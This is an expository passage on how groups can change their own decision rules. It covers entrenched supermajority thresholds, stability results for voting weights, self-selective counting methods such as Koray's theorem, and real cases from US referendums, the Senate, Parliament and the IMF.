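The rule also settles the panel's question from the beginning. The five of nine members who wanted to require six votes would need six votes to do so. Similarly, two people out of three could not impose a quorum of ten, because their own vote would not meet that quorum.

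The table applies the test to actual referendums, counting shares of the votes cast instead of shares of all members.

| Referendum | Proposed change | Votes in favour | Result | Needed under the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2000 | School bonds: two-thirds to 55% | 53.4% | Passed | Over two-thirds |
| Florida, 2006 | Constitutional amendments: majority to 60% | 57.8% | Passed | Over 60% |
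| Colorado, 2016 | Constitutional amendments, except repeals: majority to 55% | 55.7% | Passed | Over 55% |
| Arizona, 2022 | Measures that raise taxes: majority to 60% | 50.7% | Passed | Over 60% |
| North Dakota, 2026 | Constitutional amendments: majority to 60% | 44% | Failed | Over 60% |
| South Dakota, 2026 | Constitutional amendments: majority to 60% | 42% | Failed | Over 60% |
| Utah, 2026 | Initiatives that raise taxes: majority to 60% | 38% | Failed | Over 60% |

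Of the four proposals that passed, only Colorado's meets the standard.

Florida would not have adopted the 60% rule, but it might still have raised the threshold above a simple majority. If everyone who voted for 60% would also have preferred 57.7% to a simple majority, there were enough of them to set the threshold at 57.7%. The 2026 amendment on the emergency reserve, which got 59.3%, would then have passed, and the 2024 abortion amendment would still have narrowly failed.

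The test wouldn't change the result in North Dakota, where Measure 1 didn't win even a simple majority. But if the state already had a 60% rule, the 56% who prefer simple majority would be too few to bring it back. The same voters would therefore keep whichever rule they started with. Abramowitz and colleagues make it harder for a small majority to impose a high threshold, but they make it just as hard to remove one that a large majority has imposed.

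The protection can also fail when a group lowers a threshold in stages. Suppose the panel requires eight votes. Seven members want a threshold of five, one wants seven, and the last wants to keep eight. The seven can't go straight to five because they need an eighth vote. But the member who wants seven will help them lower the threshold to seven, and then they can lower it to five on their own. The model assumes that voters don't look ahead. If they did, that member might refuse the first step.

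Oregon already applies half of this rule. Since 1998, its constitution has required any measure that would impose a supermajority requirement on future popular votes to pass by at least that supermajority. It has no similar rule for measures that lower a threshold.

### Changing a rule without amending it

The written rules of the United States Senate are hard to change because ending debate on a proposal to amend them takes two-thirds of the senators voting, or 67 if all 100 vote. Ending debate on most other business takes 60 votes, a threshold that also applied to the president's nominations of judges and officials until 2013.

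In November 2013, the Democratic leader, Harry Reid, asserted that a simple majority could end debate on any nomination below the Supreme Court. The presiding officer ruled against him, as the written rule required. But senators can overturn a presiding officer's ruling by simple majority, and they did so by 52 votes to 48. The Senate now follows that precedent instead of the written rule, which still requires a larger majority. In April 2017, Republicans extended the precedent to the Supreme Court, also by 52 to 48. In September 2025, they used the same manoeuvre to let the Senate confirm lower-level nominees in large batches.

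Fifty-two senators were enough to change how the rule was interpreted, though not to amend its text. None of the three precedents covered ordinary bills, so the 60-vote rule survived there. It survived because enough senators wanted to keep it, not because the two-thirds rule protected it.

A panel could close this loophole by requiring as many votes to overrule the chair on what a rule means as to change the rule. But that would strengthen the chair. If overruling the chair took seven votes out of nine, the chair and two allies could uphold any interpretation, however strange. An outside arbiter might be better, if the panel can agree on one.

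In the United Kingdom, the House of Commons loosened a lawmaking procedure by using that same procedure. Until 1911, a bill needed the consent of both the Commons and the House of Lords. The Lords then passed the Parliament Act 1911 by 131 votes to 114, under the threat that the King would create hundreds of new members. The Act let the Commons pass most bills without the Lords' consent after a delay of about two years. In 1949, the Commons used this power to cut the delay to about one year. It later used the shortened procedure to ban hunting with dogs.

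Supporters of hunting challenged the ban in *Jackson v Attorney General* (2005). They argued that the 1911 Act had delegated a limited power to the Commons, and that a body can't use a delegated power to enlarge that power. If so, both the 1949 Act and the hunting ban were invalid. All nine judges rejected the argument. They read the 1911 Act as covering all public bills except those it specifically excluded, and it did not exclude bills to shorten the delay.

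One exception is a bill to extend the life of a parliament beyond five years, which still needs the Lords' consent. The Commons might try to get around this by using the 1911 procedure to delete the exception, then using it again to postpone an election. Several judges said this would be unlawful, but Lord Bingham, the senior judge, thought the Act's wording allowed it. The question is unsettled because the Commons has never tried it.

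Careful drafting can prevent a majority from repealing a rule's protection and then the rule itself. Suber's chapter *Entrenchment, Self-Entrenchment, and Disentrenchment of the Amendment Clause Itself* gives this example of a protective clause: "Neither rule R nor this sentence shall be amended". The words "nor this sentence" extend the protection to the clause itself.

### When ordinary power is enough

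A majority may be able to get around the stricter rule without changing it. Gafni's objection to two-level constitutions, that control of budgets and appointments can make the upper level ineffective, fits what happened in Poland. The Law and Justice party won 235 of the 460 seats in the lower house in 2015, well short of the 307 votes it needed there to amend the constitution if everyone voted. But an ordinary majority elects the judges of the Constitutional Tribunal, which decides whether laws comply with the constitution. Without amending the constitution, the new majority replaced judges whom the previous parliament had chosen, and the government refused to publish some of the tribunal's rulings.

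Five panel members who control the budget could stop paying for the count that a rule change requires. Five who appoint the secretary could choose one who never puts reform on the agenda. A group that wants its stricter rule to hold therefore has to protect the few ordinary powers the rule depends on, such as funding votes and choosing who counts them. It can't protect every appointment and budget line without losing the ability to make ordinary decisions.

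Gafni's mathematical results show that even requiring unanimity for rule changes won't preserve too high a threshold for ordinary decisions. Suppose the panel consists of three groups of three, and everyone expects each future proposal to please two groups and annoy the third, with each group equally likely to be the one annoyed. If instructions need seven votes, every proposal fails with six, and each member gets their way one time in three. With a threshold of six, every proposal would pass and each member would get their way two times in three, so all nine would vote to lower the threshold.

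Simple majority among nine equal voters is safer from being replaced. If rule changes need unanimity and indifferent members vote to keep the current rule, nine members who share the same expectations about future votes would never all agree to switch to another system of weights and thresholds, whatever those expectations are. This result covers cases that Barbera and Jackson left out, such as voters who form blocs, but it doesn't cover members who disagree about future votes.

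### What entrenchment protects

Entrenchment can keep a temporary majority from rigging the rules. If expelling someone from a nine-member panel takes seven votes, five members can't vote off the other four on their own, because they need two of those four to vote with them.

Making a rule hard to change can also make a promise believable. The small American states had reason to fear that a union would later reduce their representation, so under Article V of the Constitution, no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. Someone asked to spend a year on a public panel might want a similar assurance that the sponsor's allies can't vote to double the weight of the chair's vote halfway through.

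Voters can use entrenchment against the people in office, as Missouri's did in November 2026. Republican lawmakers there had repeatedly tried to overturn measures that citizens had passed by initiative. Voters then approved Amendment 6, which requires 80% of both chambers before lawmakers can propose changing or repealing such a measure, according to *Missouri Voters Just Made It Much Harder for Lawmakers to Overturn Citizen-Led Initiatives* (Kohler, 2026).

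But a supermajority rule protects any minority that prefers things as they are, even a powerful one. Until 1808, Article V also prohibited any amendment that would let Congress ban the import of enslaved people. That clause protected slaveholders, while enslaved people, who most needed protection, had no vote. A minority that needs change is worse off under a high threshold. Utah's 2018 initiative to expand Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, passed with barely more than half the vote. Gehrke notes that it would have needed 60% under Amendment B.

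The other main objection is that entrenchment lets earlier voters rule later ones. Thomas Jefferson wrote to Madison in 1789 that the earth belongs to the living, and calculated that every constitution should expire after 19 years. A Floridian who turned 18 in 2026 had not been born when the state adopted its 60% rule. Ordinary laws also outlive some of the voters who made them, but a later majority can repeal them with the same share of the vote it took to pass them. Repealing Florida's rule would take 60% of the vote, although it was adopted with 57.8%.

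Delay can provide some of the same protection without giving a minority a permanent veto. In Nevada, an initiative to amend the constitution must win a simple majority at two successive general elections. This gives voters two years to reconsider a change they approved in anger, but a lasting majority can still pass it. A panel could require two votes three months apart. Delay would do little to protect a minority from a lasting majority, so a group might keep supermajorities for the few rules that protect members from expulsion or the loss of their vote, and use delay for the rest. An expiry date on the stricter rule would also help, because later members would have to decide whether they still want it.

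### Whether strict rules reduce the number of amendments

These arguments assume that a strict amendment rule makes change rarer. That sounds obvious, but political scientists disagree about the evidence.

Tom Ginsburg and James Melton (2015), in *Does the constitutional amendment rule matter at all?*, compared national constitutions and found little sign that the formal difficulty of amendment explains how often countries amend them. A better predictor was how often a country had amended its previous constitution. They attribute this to "amendment culture", meaning shared attitudes about whether to adjust a constitution regularly or leave it alone. They also doubt that researchers can measure difficulty well. A two-thirds vote is easy to get in a legislature where one party holds three-quarters of the seats and hard to get where five parties share them, but an index based on the constitution's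 text scores both the same.

George Tsebelis (2022) reaches the opposite conclusion in *Constitutional Rigidity Matters*. He measures difficulty by which bodies must agree to an amendment and by what majorities. He argues that strict rules prevent frequent amendment but lenient rules only permit it, so countries with strict rules should all have few amendments, while those with lenient rules could have many or few, depending on whether anybody wants them. A study that compares only averages can miss this pattern because many countries with lenient rules also rarely amend their constitutions. Tsebelis finds the pattern among democracies, with fewer amendments and less variation where the rules are stricter.

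Tsebelis's account of what a rule can do seems more convincing, and it allows for culture to explain why countries with similar lenient rules behave so differently. Neither study can fully separate the effects of rules and culture, because countries choose their amendment rules, and a country that dislikes amendments may choose a strict one.

The effect of a higher threshold depends heavily on local voting habits, as the Dakotas show. In North Dakota, the vast majority of recent amendments won more than 60%, according to KFGO, so Measure 1 would have blocked few of them. In South Dakota, none of the ballot measures that passed in the previous five years reached 60% (DeCock 2026, *Did any SD ballot issue pass by 60% in past 5 years?*). A group considering a higher threshold can count how many of its own past decisions would have failed. The count won't account for proposals that nobody would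 have made under the stricter rule, or for campaigns that would have worked harder to meet it.

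## Letting participants set voting weights

In Barbera and Jackson's model, everyone has one vote, so nobody can gain by changing whose vote counts for more. If a group can also vote on voting weights, a *winning coalition* (a set of voters who together can pass a proposal) can give itself more weight at everyone else's expense.

Suppose five people decide everything by simple majority, and each is as likely to support a future proposal as to oppose it, whatever the others do. A voter gets their way when at least two of the other four agree with them, which happens 11 times in 16, or 68.75% of the time. Three of the five now propose to keep one vote each and leave the other two with none. Each of the three would then get their way when at least one of the other two remaining voters agreed, or 75% of the time. All three gain, and their three votes are a majority, so the proposal passes. The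 two people without votes now get their way only 50% of the time.

On the same assumption, members of the nine-person panel also do better as fewer of them share the weight:

| Members who share all the weight equally | Each one's chance of getting their way |
|---|---|
| 9 | 63.7% |
| 7 | 65.6% |
| 5 | 68.8% |
| 3 | 75.0% |
| 1 | 100% |

The group that controls the panel can therefore shrink in stages, as it could by expulsion. Five of the nine members first take all the voting weight, and then three of those five do the same. Unlike with expulsion, everyone keeps their seat, but six members' votes no longer have any weight.

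The process stops at three voters if people vote only for changes that benefit them. Two of the three could shut out the third and require both their votes to pass anything, but each would still get their way 75% of the time.

### Which weights would last

Gafni works out which rules would survive votes like these. Voters still judge a rule by how often they expect to get their way, but a challenger can now propose new weights as well as a new threshold. In a weighted rule, voter $i$ has weight $w_i$, and a proposal with the set of supporters $S$ passes if

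$$\sum_{i\in S}w_i>T,\qquad\text{where } T\ge\tfrac12\sum_i w_i$$

Because $T$ is at least half the total weight, two separate groups can't both win. Gafni also studies a larger class called *simple games*, which includes every rule under which extra support never hurts a proposal, unanimous support passes it and unanimous opposition defeats it. Some simple games let two separate groups win.

Gafni assumes that the voters share one belief about how future votes will split, and applies three tests to a voting rule. A rule passes the optimistic test if it would survive under at least one such belief, and the pessimistic test if it would survive under all of them. For the third test, Gafni assumes that voters decide independently and all have the same probability of supporting a proposal. Gafni calls the voters unbiased when this probability is one half, as in the examples above.

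The results also depend on how people vote when they expect to do equally well under both rules. Gafni first assumes that they might vote either way, so a rule is self-stable only if it survives however they vote. The alternative is to assume that they always vote to keep the current rule. Gafni finds this natural in the short term, but over a long enough period indifferent people may vote for almost anything.

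| Test | Indifferent voters may vote either way | Indifferent voters keep the current rule |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic: some belief | Every weighted rule survives | Every weighted rule survives |
| Pessimistic: every belief | No weighted rule survives | A dictator, an equal trio, or a leader who needs one partner |
| Unbiased, independent voters | Among simple games, only a dictator survives; among weighted rules, a very lopsided one does too | With three, four or five voters, the same weighted rules as in the row above |

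The optimistic test is easy to pass. Suppose everyone expects a single proposal that three of the five voters support. Those three will win under simple majority, so they have no reason to change the rule, and the other two don't have enough votes to change it. To ensure that no voter is indifferent between two different rules, Gafni uses a belief in which each possible split of votes is more likely than all the less likely splits combined. Each voter's preference between two rules then depends on the most likely split where the rules give different results. A group with suitable expectations could therefore keep any weights, including equal ones.

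The pessimistic test is very hard to pass if indifferent people may vote for change. If everyone expects all future votes to be unanimous, all weighted rules lead to the same decisions, so the whole group might vote for any of them, and even a dictator might step down. Gafni mentions the Roman emperor Diocletian, who was ill when he gave up power, but treats such cases as rare.

If indifferent voters vote to keep the current rule, three kinds of weighted rule will stay in place whatever the participants believe. In the first, one person decides alone. In the second, three people have one vote each and the rest have none. In the third, a leader has a veto but needs support from at least one partner on a fixed list. Under all three, no winning coalition needs more than two people. Two people who can win together already get their way whenever they agree. A new rule could help one of them only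 when they disagree, and then it would hurt the other, so they never both vote for it.

### From three voters to one

To prove that only a dictator survives among simple games, call the five voters I, J, K, L and M. Any three can pass a proposal, including I, J and K. Someone proposes letting two pairs, K with I and K with J, also pass proposals without a third vote.

Five unbiased voters can produce 32 lists of yes and no votes, all equally likely. The change affects only two of them, the one where only I and K vote yes and the one where only J and K vote yes. Both proposals used to fail and would now pass. K supports both and gains. I and J each support one and oppose the other, so they break even. L and M oppose both and lose.

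| Voter | Chance now | Chance after the change | Vote on the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 0.6875 | 0.75 | Yes |
| I and J | 0.6875 | 0.6875 | Indifferent |
| L and M | 0.6875 | 0.625 | No |

If I and J vote yes, the change passes with three votes. If they vote to keep the status quo, it gets only K's vote and fails.

The argument works for any winning coalition of two or more people that needs every member to win. A proposal could pick two members and let the coalition win without either one, but not without both. It would add outsiders where necessary, so that the change affects only losing groups that would win with any additional member. The two members break even and any others gain, so the whole coalition might vote yes. Only a dictator, who is a winning coalition of one, is safe from such a proposal.

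The proof relies on I and J giving power to K and getting nothing in return. They also lose nothing by it, so a small favour from K could persuade them.

The altered rule would also let participants I and K pass an instruction and J, L and M pass its opposite. Most groups would reject such a rule at once, and no choice of weights can produce it, because two separate groups can't each have more than half the total weight.

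If only weighted rules can replace one another, at least one other kind of rule survives, and it is barely more equal than a dictatorship. Give one voter a weight of 5 and the other four a weight of 1 each, and require more than 5 to pass a proposal. The heavy voter then needs one ally to pass a proposal, and the other four can pass nothing without the heavy voter. The heavy voter loses only when nobody else supports a proposal they want, so they get their way 31 times in 32, or about 97% of the time. Each of the others gets their way 17 times in 32, or about 53%. The only other weighted rule the heavy voter would accept is one that makes them dictator, but that would reduce the others to 50%, so none of them would vote for it.

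How indifference is treated therefore determines whether power must end up with one person, but for five unbiased voters, equal votes don't survive either way. Gafni counts 1,683 weighted rules for such a group, and only 80 survive even when indifferent voters always keep the current rule: 5 dictatorships, 10 trios, and 65 in which a leader needs a partner. Simple majority with equal votes isn't among them because all three members of a trio strictly gain by taking the weight for themselves.

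Allowing unequal weights causes the problem. If the same five people could change only the threshold, simple majority would be the only self-stable rule, as Barbera and Jackson found.

Azrieli and Kim (2016), in *On the self-(in)stability of weighted majority rules*, had already found that few weighted rules are self-stable. According to Gafni, these are the same rules that pass the pessimistic test when indifferent voters keep the current rule. Azrieli and Kim assume that people vote independently, but they let any rule challenge the current one, even a rule that decides partly by chance. Gafni allows votes to be correlated in any way but compares weighted rules only with each other. Finding the same rules with two different models makes it less likely that the result comes from a quirk of either one.

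Hermida-Rivera (2025), in *Minimal Stable Voting Rules*, assumes that voters want power for its own sake. Under this assumption, rules are stable only if some voter has a veto, and the common combination of a simple majority for ordinary decisions and two-thirds for amendments is not stable.

### Ways to keep votes equal

People who look ahead may refuse to join a coalition that will later drop them. If five of the nine panel members take all the voting weight, each one's chance of getting the outcome they want rises from 63.7% to 68.8%. But three of the five can then take all the weight for themselves, which leaves the other two at 50%. If those two can guess that they will be dropped, they should refuse at the start.

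Equal votes don't survive in a group of five, even when members have foresight. The first trio to form can take all the voting weight in one step, and none of its members needs to fear losing their share next, because no two of them would both gain from a further change. Gafni finds that foresight adds 86 weighted rules to the 80 that already survive. One of these gives a chair two votes and the other four members one each, with four votes needed to pass anything. The chair gets their way 81% of the time and each of the others 62.5%. On average, 3.31 of the five get the result they want, compared with 3.25 when a trio rules and 3.44 under equal votes. Gafni checked groups of up to five, so it's unclear how much foresight would help a panel of nine.

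A two-level constitution offers firmer protection. Gafni's proof that nine equal voters with the same expectations would never unanimously abandon simple majority also covers unequal weights, provided that the heavier side always wins and ties can't occur. Write $u_i(f)$ for voter $i$'s chance of getting their way under the current rule $f$, and $u_i(f')$ for their chance under a replacement. Wherever the two rules differ, the replacement lets the lighter side win. Adding up the voters' gains and losses by weight therefore gives

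$$\sum_i w_i\,[u_i(f')-u_i(f)]\le 0$$

Not everyone can gain, so at least one voter has no reason to give up the current rule.

Unanimity protects unfair weights just as well as fair ones. Suppose one member of a group of five starts with three votes and the others have one each, with four votes needed to win. The same proof applies, so the group would keep those weights, and it would also keep a dictator. A sponsor who plans to require unanimity for changing the weights should therefore choose the starting weights with great care.

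The panel of nine could require eight votes to change the weights, rather than unanimity. If its members are unbiased and independent, requiring seven isn't enough, because seven members could take all the weight and each raise their chance of getting their way by about two percentage points. Eight members have no such incentive, since their average chance is already 63.7%, the most any rule can give them.

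However, a gain of two points may not be worth a quarrel, and the model leaves out any dislike of taking votes from colleagues. It also assumes that people care only about winning. Gafni considers another version in which voters also share an interest in correct decisions. Larger groups then make fewer mistakes, so members of a large group have a reason to keep it large.

### Members who weight one another

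Members could judge one another instead of voting on a list of weights. The philosopher Keith Lehrer and the mathematician Carl Wagner described a way to do this in their 1981 book *Rational Consensus in Science and Society*, building on earlier work by John French and Morris DeGroot. Their method applies to groups that disagree about a number. Each member divides one unit of weight among everyone in the group, including themselves. Each then uses the weights they assigned to average everyone's figures, and replaces their own figure with the result. They repeat this with the same weights until they agree.

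Suppose three people, A, B and C, have to choose a quorum. A wants 60%, B wants 40% and C wants 20%.

| Member | Weight given to A | To B | To C | Starting figure | After one round | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 60% | 48% | 44.8% | 43.9% |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 40% | 42% | 43.0% | 43.4% |
| C | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 20% | 38% | 42.2% | 43.2% |

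They end up at about 43.6%. This is what they would get by averaging their starting figures once, with weights of about 0.43 for A, 0.32 for B and 0.25 for C. These final weights don't depend on the figures. If $w_{ij}$ is the weight that member $i$ gives to member $j$, the final weights $\pi_j$ satisfy

$$\pi_j=\sum_i \pi_i w_{ij},\qquad \sum_j\pi_j=1$$

A member's final weight is therefore the average of the weights everyone gave them, weighted by each giver's own final weight. The process settles whenever everyone gives everyone some weight, and it often settles even when some people give others none.

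Now suppose A fills in the form differently, giving 0.8 to A and 0.1 each to B and C. A's final weight rises from 0.43 to 0.60, and the quorum becomes 48.5%. B and C think no better of A than before. If A keeps a share $s$ and the other two still give A 0.3 each, A's final weight is

$$\frac{0.3}{1.3-s}$$

At $s=0.9$ this is 0.75, and at $s=1$ it is 1. With $s=1$, A would never move, and repeated averaging would bring B and C to A's figure.

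Lehrer argued that refusing to average is dogmatic because it in effect gives everyone else a weight of zero. Martini, Sprenger and Colyvan (2012) reply in *Resolving Disagreement Through Mutual Respect* that this argument can persuade only people who already accept the method. Someone may respect a colleague's judgement and still see no reason to move towards it, or may move once and then agree to disagree.

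They also see no clear reason to use this kind of average. The group could instead use a weighted geometric mean, which raises each figure to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. With the original weights, A, B and C would then settle on 40.0% instead of 43.6%. So even when members judge one another, someone still has to choose an aggregation rule.

Repeating the process is also a problem because B has already allowed for A's expertise in the first round. In the second, B moves again only because the others have moved, although nobody has learned anything new about quorums. Lehrer and Wagner answered that later rounds could use different weights. The first set would reflect who knows about the subject, the next would reflect who is good at recognising such people, and so on. Martini and colleagues doubt that anyone can make judgements several levels up, and object that these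 judgements would count as much as the simpler ones. They also cite research in which the people others regarded as experts mostly performed no better.

Martini and colleagues do defend the method for questions of taste or value. When friends are choosing a restaurant, a weight can express how much one person cares about pleasing another. If one friend hardly changes her position after the first round, the others learn that she feels strongly and have a reason to move further towards her. Martini and colleagues accept the objection that this amounts to "a covert dictatorship" for questions of fact, where a stubborn person may be wrong. They don't accept it for questions of value, because nobody can tell from the outside whether a vegan who insists on one restaurant has a strong preference or is unwilling to compromise, and her friends want to accommodate her anyway.

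That defence works for friends who want to agree, but it is less convincing for a panel that sets voting weights. A member who wants more power can get it by claiming to feel strongly, and loses nothing by making the claim. The researchers at 412 Food Rescue averaged participants' views on group weights only once, so no answer could gain influence from round to round.

The simplest fix is to ignore the weight that people give themselves. If A, B and C divide their whole unit between the other two in the same proportions as before, the final weights are about 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31, and A can no longer gain weight by claiming a larger share. But two allies can still cheat by giving each other everything. If A and B do this, C ends up with no weight, however highly they really think of C.

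### When the largest voter can block a change

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial difficulty, has had to decide on voting weights for decades. IMF records list 191 members, each with a quota that determines how much money it pays in. Every member gets some basic votes, plus additional votes based on its quota. The United States has about 16.5% of the votes, Japan and China about 6.1% each, Germany 5.3%, and France and the United Kingdom 4.0% each.

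Most IMF decisions need only a majority of the votes cast, but changing the quotas takes 85% of all votes. The United States has 16.5%, so it alone can block any change to the weights, including one that would end this veto. Boston University (2025) notes that the European countries can also block a new quota formula if they act together.

The current formula, which the members agreed in 2008, is meant to reflect each country's place in the world economy. Applying it strictly would cut the American share to 13.99% and raise China's from 6.08% to 13.84%, according to Boston University. The other members would then have 86% of the votes and could change the quotas without American consent. Boston University calls this option a "non-starter" in negotiations. It would also reduce the shares of the poorest countries, which gives them a reason to object too.

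IMF members last agreed to shift voting shares in 2010. The change also needed approval from the US Congress, which took more than five years (Devex, *3 things to know about IMF quota reform*), and it took effect in 2016. In December 2023, members completed their sixteenth general review. They raised all quotas by 50% but left voting shares unchanged, although many countries had asked for a shift. Central Banking's *IMF members approve 50% increase in quotas* reports that the decision wasn't unanimous.

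Even that increase still needs approval from Congress. In April 2026 the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, expected approval within the year, according to Reuters' *IMF’s Georgieva says finalizing quota review would ensure ‘scary’ lending firepower* (2026). In mid-October the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the administration was still working to secure it. *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026) reports that he also said future shifts in quota shares should reflect countries' relative positions in the world economy and follow a new formula.

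The members have started a seventeenth review and agreed to develop that formula, but they disagree about whether the old one still meets its own principles. In April 2026 the IMF (2026) published its *Diriyah Guiding Principles* for the negotiations. Under these principles, shares should better reflect members' economic positions and protect the poorest members, but no single review should bring "excessive change" in any member's share. The limit on change makes agreement easier, since no country has to give up much at once, but a country whose economy has grown quickly may wait through several reviews for the weight the formula would give it.

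Some proposals would protect the American veto even if the American share of votes fell. An article from the World Economic Forum considers a two-part reform that might push the American share below 15% while Congress decided whether to pay for a larger quota. To win American support, it suggests, the IMF's governors could promise not to consider any decision that needs 85% of the vote without American consent until the United States recovered its votes.

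A small panel can create the same kind of veto by accident. Suppose the nine members give the chair two votes, making ten in all, and require nine of the ten to change the weights. The chair can then block any change alone, because the other eight members have only eight votes, while any other member can be outvoted nine to one. The others therefore can't take back the second vote without the chair's consent. The panel could avoid this by counting people instead of votes when it decides on weights, so that eight of the nine members could return the chair to one vote.

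## Letting participants choose the counting method and the criteria

Even if all nine panel members keep one vote each, they may disagree about how to count the votes. With two options this hardly matters, because the option most members prefer wins under all the usual methods. With three or more, each method can produce a different winner, so the vote on the method can decide the result.

### One panel, three methods

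Suppose the panel has four drafts of an instruction and ranks them like this:

| Members | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | B | D | C | A |
| 2 | C | B | D | A |
| 2 | D | B | C | A |
| 3 | A | C | B | D |

Plurality chooses A, which has three first choices against two each for B, C and D. The Borda count, which here gives three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third, chooses B with 17 points. C gets 16, D gets 12 and A gets 9. Pairwise majority, the Condorcet method that Python's developers used, chooses C, which beats A by six votes to three and both B and D by five to four.

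The panel now votes on which of the three methods to use, and each member ranks the methods by the drafts they would produce. No method produces D, so the two members who like D best rank Borda first because it produces their second choice.

| Members | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Borda | Pairwise majority | Plurality |
| 2 | Pairwise majority | Borda | Plurality |
| 3 | Plurality | Pairwise majority | Borda |

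If the panel counts this vote by plurality, Borda wins with four first choices. If it counts by Borda, pairwise majority wins with 11 points, ahead of Borda with 10 and plurality with 6. Pairwise majority is the only method that wins when it is used to count the vote. A panel that started with plurality and used each winning method to count the next vote would move to Borda and then to pairwise majority. Its instruction would change from A to B to C, although nobody had changed their mind about the drafts.

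This happens because D has dropped out. Two members had placed D between B and C, which put B two points ahead of C on each of their ballots. Without D, B is only one point ahead on each, so C overtakes B. Kamwa and Merlin (2014) calculate how likely each new ranking is when one of four candidates drops out under methods of this kind.

The result also depends on which methods are on the list. Koray and Slinko, in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions*, give an example with 19 voters and the same four kinds of ballot. They add a fourth method, a runoff between the two options with the most first choices, which picks the one option that none of the other methods picks. The voters then rank the four methods as they rank the four options, so every method chooses itself. Without the runoff, plurality loses to Borda and Borda loses to pairwise majority, as on the panel. A supporter of plurality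 could therefore keep it from losing by adding another method to the list.

### Koray's theorem

A group that uses pairwise majority to choose its voting rule will choose pairwise majority whenever one option beats all the others, but sometimes no option does. Suppose three people rank three drafts in the orders A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Whichever draft the group's fallback rule picks, two of the three people will prefer the same other draft.

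If the fallback picks A, somebody can propose that the third person decide alone, which would produce C. Two of the three prefer C to A, so a majority votes to make the third person a dictator. Plurality and Borda fail in the same way, because both are equivalent to a majority vote when there are only two rules to choose from.

Koray (2000), in *Self‐Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard‐Satterthwaite Theorems*, proved that no clever method avoids this problem. If there are at least three options, and a rule always picks a single winner, only a dictatorship meets all of these conditions:

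- *Unanimity*: if everyone ranks the same option first, the rule picks it.
- *Neutrality*: the rule treats all options alike, so if two drafts swap names on every ballot, they also swap places in the result. A supermajority threshold isn't neutral because it favours the status quo, so the theorem doesn't cover the thresholds that Barbera and Jackson studied.
- *Universal self-selectivity*: the rule chooses itself whatever the voters' rankings are and whichever neutral rules it competes with. Voters rank rules only by their results. If they are indifferent between some rules, it is enough that the rule chooses itself under one way of breaking the ties.

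A dictatorship passes the last test easily, since no other rule can give the dictator a better result.

The proof relies on Kenneth Arrow's theorem of 1951, which concerns rules that combine individual rankings into a group ranking. Arrow required the group to prefer one option to another whenever everyone does. He also required *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which means that the group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two. With three or more options, only a dictatorship satisfies both conditions.

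A rule that always chooses itself must satisfy a version of Arrow's second condition. Suppose a rule picks B from the panel's four drafts, and the members use it to choose between itself and two rivals, one that would pick A and one that would pick C. The members rank these three rules as they rank A, B and C, so the rule chooses itself only if it would also pick B from those three drafts. Removing a losing draft must therefore never change the winner. The Borda count broke this condition when D dropped out. Koray shows that any rule that meets the condition can be used to build a group ranking that satisfies Arrow's conditions, so the rule must be a dictatorship. Gafni notes that later work extended the result to two options.

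### Barring the worst rivals

Koray and Slinko think this test is too hard, because a rule has to survive against the "most ridiculous rules that no society will ever contemplate using". They suppose that a constitution bars any rule that can pick one option when everyone prefers another. If the remaining rival rules are varied enough and there are at least three voters, one more kind of rule survives. It discards every option that everyone ranks below the same alternative, then picks the remaining option that one particular person likes least. Koray and Slinko call that person a Pareto anti-dictator and argue that the rule gives nobody an unfair advantage.

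If one of the three members who like draft A had this role, the panel would adopt D. But that member could rank A last on the ballot. The other two would still rank A first, so it would remain a candidate and the panel would adopt it. The theory rules out this trick by assuming that everyone's true rankings are known. A real panel would have given one member a good chance of dictating the result.

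Allowing only rules that pick some voter's first choice helps even less. Koray and Unel (2003) showed in *Characterization of self-selective social choice functions on the tops-only domain* that dictatorship is still the only neutral and unanimous rule that is self-selective under this restriction.

### How often common methods choose themselves

A panel doesn't need a method that beats every conceivable rival. It may only be choosing from a short list. Diss and Merlin (2010), in *On the stability of a triplet of scoring rules*, asked how often at least one of plurality, Borda and anti-plurality would choose itself. They let voters rank the methods for any reason, with every ranking equally likely. In a large group, the answer is about 84% of the time. All three methods pick the same winner in about 53.5% of cases, and that winner is one of the three, so it has chosen itself. In the other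 46.5%, the chance that at least one method chooses itself is two in three:

$$0.535+0.465\times\tfrac23\approx0.845$$

The figure is higher if voters care only about results. In *On the stability of a scoring rules set under the IAC hypothesis*, Diss, Louichi and colleagues assume that every division of a large electorate among the six possible rankings is equally likely. They find that at least one of the methods chooses itself either 98.17% or 100% of the time, depending on how they count voters who are indifferent between two methods.

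In one of their examples, 41 voters choose between plurality, Borda and anti-plurality. Plurality and Borda pick the same option, and anti-plurality picks another, which 21 of the voters prefer. If the group counts the people on each side, anti-plurality wins by 21 to 20 and so selects itself. If voters instead split their points between methods they rank equally, none of the three selects itself, because plurality and Borda select anti-plurality, while anti-plurality selects the other two. So a group voting on methods also needs a rule for indifference.

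A high percentage of stable cases doesn't mean that the group will agree. Diss and colleagues count even deadlocks as stable, because in a deadlock each method chooses itself. In other cases two methods choose themselves, and the group keeps whichever it started with.

### Picking the most consistent method

Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, avoid a vote on methods altogether. They split the voters into two groups at random, apply each method to both groups and measure how much the two results differ. After many random splits, they choose the method with the smallest average difference. If $\sigma^{(1)}$ and $\sigma^{(2)}$ are the two groups' ballots, $f$ is a method and $d$ counts the pairs of options that the two results order differently, with half a point for ties, the chosen method minimises

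$$\mathbb{E}\big[d\big(f(\sigma^{(1)}),f(\sigma^{(2)})\big)\big]$$

Suppose a third of the voters rank three drafts in the order A, B, C, a third rank them A, C, B and a third rank them B, C, A. Nobody puts C first, so plurality nearly always ranks it last in both groups. The same number of voters put each draft last, so anti-plurality's results depend on how the voters happen to fall into the two groups. The procedure therefore chooses plurality.

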